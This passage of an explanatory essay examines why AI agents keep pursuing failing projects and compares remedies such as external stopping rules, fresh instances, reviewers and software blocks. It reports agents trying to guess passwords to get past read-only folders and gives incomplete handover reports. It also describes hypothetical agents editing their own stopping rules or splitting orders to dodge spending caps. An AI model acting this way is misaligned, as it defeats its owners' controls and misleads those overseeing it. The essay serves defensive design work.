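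An agent's past spending can still be evidence of how reliable its estimates are. Suppose it expected the whole project to cost 80, but has already spent 80 and estimates that finishing will cost another 30. The total is now heading for 110, an overrun of 37.5 per cent. If the estimate for the remaining work is just as optimistic, finishing will cost about 41 instead of 30, so the past spending strengthens the case for stopping.

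This kind of optimism is common in language models. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models partway through tasks how much more of a resource, such as tokens or money, they would need. In all twenty combinations of model and task type, the guesses were too low more often than too high.

### Stopping rules outside the agent

The owner could decide at the start that the agent must stop using supplier A after three late deliveries in any ten orders. The harness would count late deliveries in the delivery records and refuse further orders to A once the limit was reached. The agent must not be able to edit the rule or the records, because an agent that had come to trust A could raise the limit and write a note justifying the change.

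Even a simple rule can catch many failing runs. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that stopped software-repair agents based only on how many steps they had taken. They set the threshold to stop no more than about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. For Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, the rule caught 50.9 per cent of failing runs and saved 33.7 per cent of all tokens. With the same limit on false alarms, a small trained model that used the task and the agent's recent steps caught 68.3 per cent of failing runs and saved 49.0 per cent of tokens.

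Agents tend to recognise late that they are going to fail. Lin and colleagues recorded complete runs, replayed them up to successive points, and asked the same model whether it could still finish within its budget. In runs that eventually failed, the models still answered yes more than 70 per cent of the time after 60 per cent of the budget had been used. Stopping whenever a model declared the task impossible would still have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, but it would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

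Agents are much less likely to persist with a failing task when they have an explicit way out. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software repairs that they could not complete without outside help, for example because the folder was read-only. The agents usually had enough evidence of this after seven or eight steps, but they then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34.0 per cent of runs continued to the limit of 80 steps. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a person, along with instructions to use it, that share fell to 6.7 per cent.

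The agents could already have ended their runs honestly without this tool, so they hadn't kept going for lack of a way to stop. The tool resembles the remedy of making failure less threatening, because it presents stopping as an acceptable result. But the agents may have just followed the new instruction, and the experiment didn't test the tool and the instruction separately.

One small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, used the tool in only 19.7 per cent of the blocked runs. Chen and colleagues then added a program that recognised a pattern of failures and reminded the agent to review what work was still possible. On a new set of tasks, the program raised the share of blocked runs that the agent handed over from 16.3 to 42.5 per cent.

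In all these tests, the agents worked on a single task without notes from earlier days. Nobody appears to have tested a preset stopping rule on an agent whose memory includes its own earlier arguments for carrying on.

### Starting again with a fresh instance

Whenever their trained monitor predicted failure, Wang and colleagues started a fresh instance, which is a new run of the same model without the old run's context. Some fresh instances received nothing from the old run. Others could inspect, apply or discard the old run's code changes, but did not see the reasoning behind them.

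With Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs. The researchers also knew how each of these runs would have ended if it had continued. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | Fresh start with nothing | Fresh start with the old changes on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among 114 runs that would have failed | 23 | 33 |
| Failures among 80 runs that would have succeeded | 22 | 7 |
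| Net gain in successful runs | 1 | 26 |

Starting from nothing rescued 23 runs and ruined 22, so the success rate rose only from 66.6 to 66.8 per cent. Keeping the old changes available raised the success rate to 71.8 per cent, but it increased token use by 43.8 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent for starting from nothing.

In the handover, the fresh instance learned that the old run had been stopped because it seemed unlikely to succeed, and that its changes might be right, incomplete or mistaken. The software had not applied those changes, and the agent was instructed to reproduce the original fault first. This gave it a chance to see the problem for itself before it saw the old answer.

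Wang and colleagues left out a written summary of the old run because they had noticed that long summaries tied the new run to the old mistakes. Their main comparison has no version with such a summary, so it doesn't show how much harm the old reasoning would have done.

For the forecasting tool, a fresh instance should receive:

- the estimates of 30 to finish and 20 in return, with the evidence for each
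- the remaining budget of 20
- the unfinished tool and the results of its tests, including the failures
- any promises to customers, and the cost of breaking them
- other uses for the money.

The instance that decides whether to continue should not receive the diary entries that argue for the project, or be told that the project was its own idea. The prompt also should not ask it to imagine itself in its predecessor's position, since that made people escalate. It can decide without knowing about the 80, but whoever estimates the remaining cost needs to know. One instance could therefore study the full log and estimate that cost, and another could decide from the estimate alone. Nobody appears to have tested this division of work.

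Separating facts from justifications takes some care. An agent might write in its diary that the tool will pay for itself because a retailer has asked to license it. The fresh instance should receive the retailer's message, which is evidence about the return, without the diary's conclusion. It can then notice if the retailer only asked for a price.

A fresh instance has the same training and may make the same misjudgement. If a model shows no self-justification, like o4-mini in the first experiment by Barkett and colleagues, a fresh instance could help only by starting without the misleading text in its context.

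### A reviewer with the power to stop

A separate reviewer can watch the agent and end a hopeless run, but only if it can recognise one. Vats (2026), in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, tested such reviewers on Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents working through 21 computing tasks. The reviewer was either a set of fixed rules, a small language model, or Jev, a cheap model designed to choose among fixed options. When an agent kept failing or repeating itself, the reviewer could let it continue, advise it to investigate or change approach, or end the run.

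None of the three reviewers ended a run in the 189 trials that used them. Jev raised the cost per attempt by 19 per cent and left the success rate at 73.0 per cent, the same as with no reviewer. Part of the extra cost came from asking agents to check finished work that was usually right. All 15 attempts at one task across the study failed, and each ran until it hit a limit on time or money.

Jev assigned almost the same probability of abandoning to failed and successful runs, so lowering its threshold for stopping would not have helped much. The monitor in Wang and colleagues' study was trained on thousands of repair attempts with known outcomes. A shop owner won't have that many finished projects to train a reviewer on, and may do better with a few rules about deliveries and costs.

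Advice from a model that cannot stop the agent has uncertain value too. Wang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 correct agents as they worked. The success rate rose from 48.2 to 52.4 per cent for a weaker agent and fell from 66.6 to 63.4 per cent for a stronger one, but either change could be due to chance.

A reviewer could also talk to the agent before deciding. This might reveal useful facts, but it would expose the reviewer to the agent's arguments. When copies of o4-mini discussed an investment as equals, they mostly continued it, so it seems safer for the reviewer to read the records and decide alone.

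### Deciding as if the project were new

The owner could also schedule reviews that treat the project as a new proposal. For the forecasting tool, the reviewer would ask whether the shop would pay 30 today to finish somebody else's half-built tool for an expected return of 20. Arkes and Blumer's test with the radar-evading plane suggests that this could reduce the influence of past spending.

No published test appears to have put an agent through regular reviews of this kind. Lin and colleagues asked models for a new judgement at every turn, but the models saw the whole history each time and judged whether they could finish, not whether finishing was worthwhile.

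Frequent reviews can also end good projects by accident. Suppose that each weekly review has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly cancelling a sound project, and that these errors are independent. The chance that the project survives twenty reviews is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

To keep the total risk of wrongful cancellation at 10 per cent, each review could be wrong only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, deal with this by limiting how many would-be successes all the checks together can cut off. Their method checks a model's internal activity for signs of failure during the first few rounds of a task and divides that limit among the rounds. When they aimed to keep 90 per cent of the successful runs, it saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best single check. A shop owner usually can't see inside a commercial model, but she could apply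 the same principle by holding fewer reviews or requiring two bad reviews in a row.

### Blocking an action and forbidding it

A rule in a prompt works only if the model interprets and follows it. Akkil and colleagues argue that such a rule is only a soft constraint, because it depends on the model's training and can fail under pressure or after long drift. With a block in software, the agent requests an action and a separate program checks whether certain conditions hold. If they don't, the program stops the action, regardless of what the agent has concluded about it.

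The paper's simulated town enforced some rules in software and stated others only as text. The software rejected votes cast outside the town hall, but the ban on arson was only text, so the arson tool still worked. In the paper's breakdown of the mixed world, 25 of Mira's 102 violations were fires. Blocking the tool would have prevented those 25, but not the other 77, which were thefts and acts of violence.

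Blocking an action doesn't change the belief that led to it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, read-only folders stopped the agents from editing the files, but many agents kept looking for a way round the restriction, and some tried to guess passwords.

In the shop, the harness might refuse any order to supplier A above 500 dollars. An agent that still thinks A is dependable could place three orders of 400 dollars, or persuade the owner to raise the limit. A monthly cap on all spending with A would prevent the first workaround. Akkil and colleagues also recognise that loosely specified blocks can fail. Even a well-designed block only limits losses while someone corrects the notes. If the notes stay the same, the agent may start ordering again as soon as the block is lifted. The harness could therefore trigger an audit of the notes behind an order whenever it refuses one.

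### What stopping costs

Every remedy that makes stopping easier will end some projects that should have continued. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents with the hand-off tool gave up in ten runs on a fault that would have cleared after two failed attempts. Nine of those runs used GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 per cent.

Stopping can also waste what the agent has learned. In the same experiment, agents almost always named the obstacle when they handed over a problem, but in 35.7 per cent of their reports they gave an incomplete account of what they had already done or checked. Whoever takes over may have to repeat that work. A handover form with separate spaces for finished work, failed attempts and untested changes would make gaps easier to spot.

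Other people may have relied on the project continuing. Supplier A might have turned away another customer to reserve stock for the shop. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 people in which decision-makers who escalated their commitment earned more trust. If an agent cancels whenever the figures turn slightly negative, suppliers may start asking for payment in advance. The owner should count such harm as a reason against stopping, but someone other than the agent should estimate it, because protecting the shop's reputation is also a convenient excuse for continuing.

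Clearing the agent's memory creates the opposite danger, that it will repeat its mistake. If the agent forgets the forecasting tool and later reads the original proposal, the same model will probably approve it again and could spend another 80 units. Du's debugging assistant had this problem and retried the same harmful fix every Monday. A bare note that the project failed would prevent the repeat, but it could stop the agent from ever reconsidering. A better note would give the date, the 80 units spent, the estimates that finishing would cost 30 and return 20, and a condition for reconsidering, such as the expected return exceeding the cost to finish.
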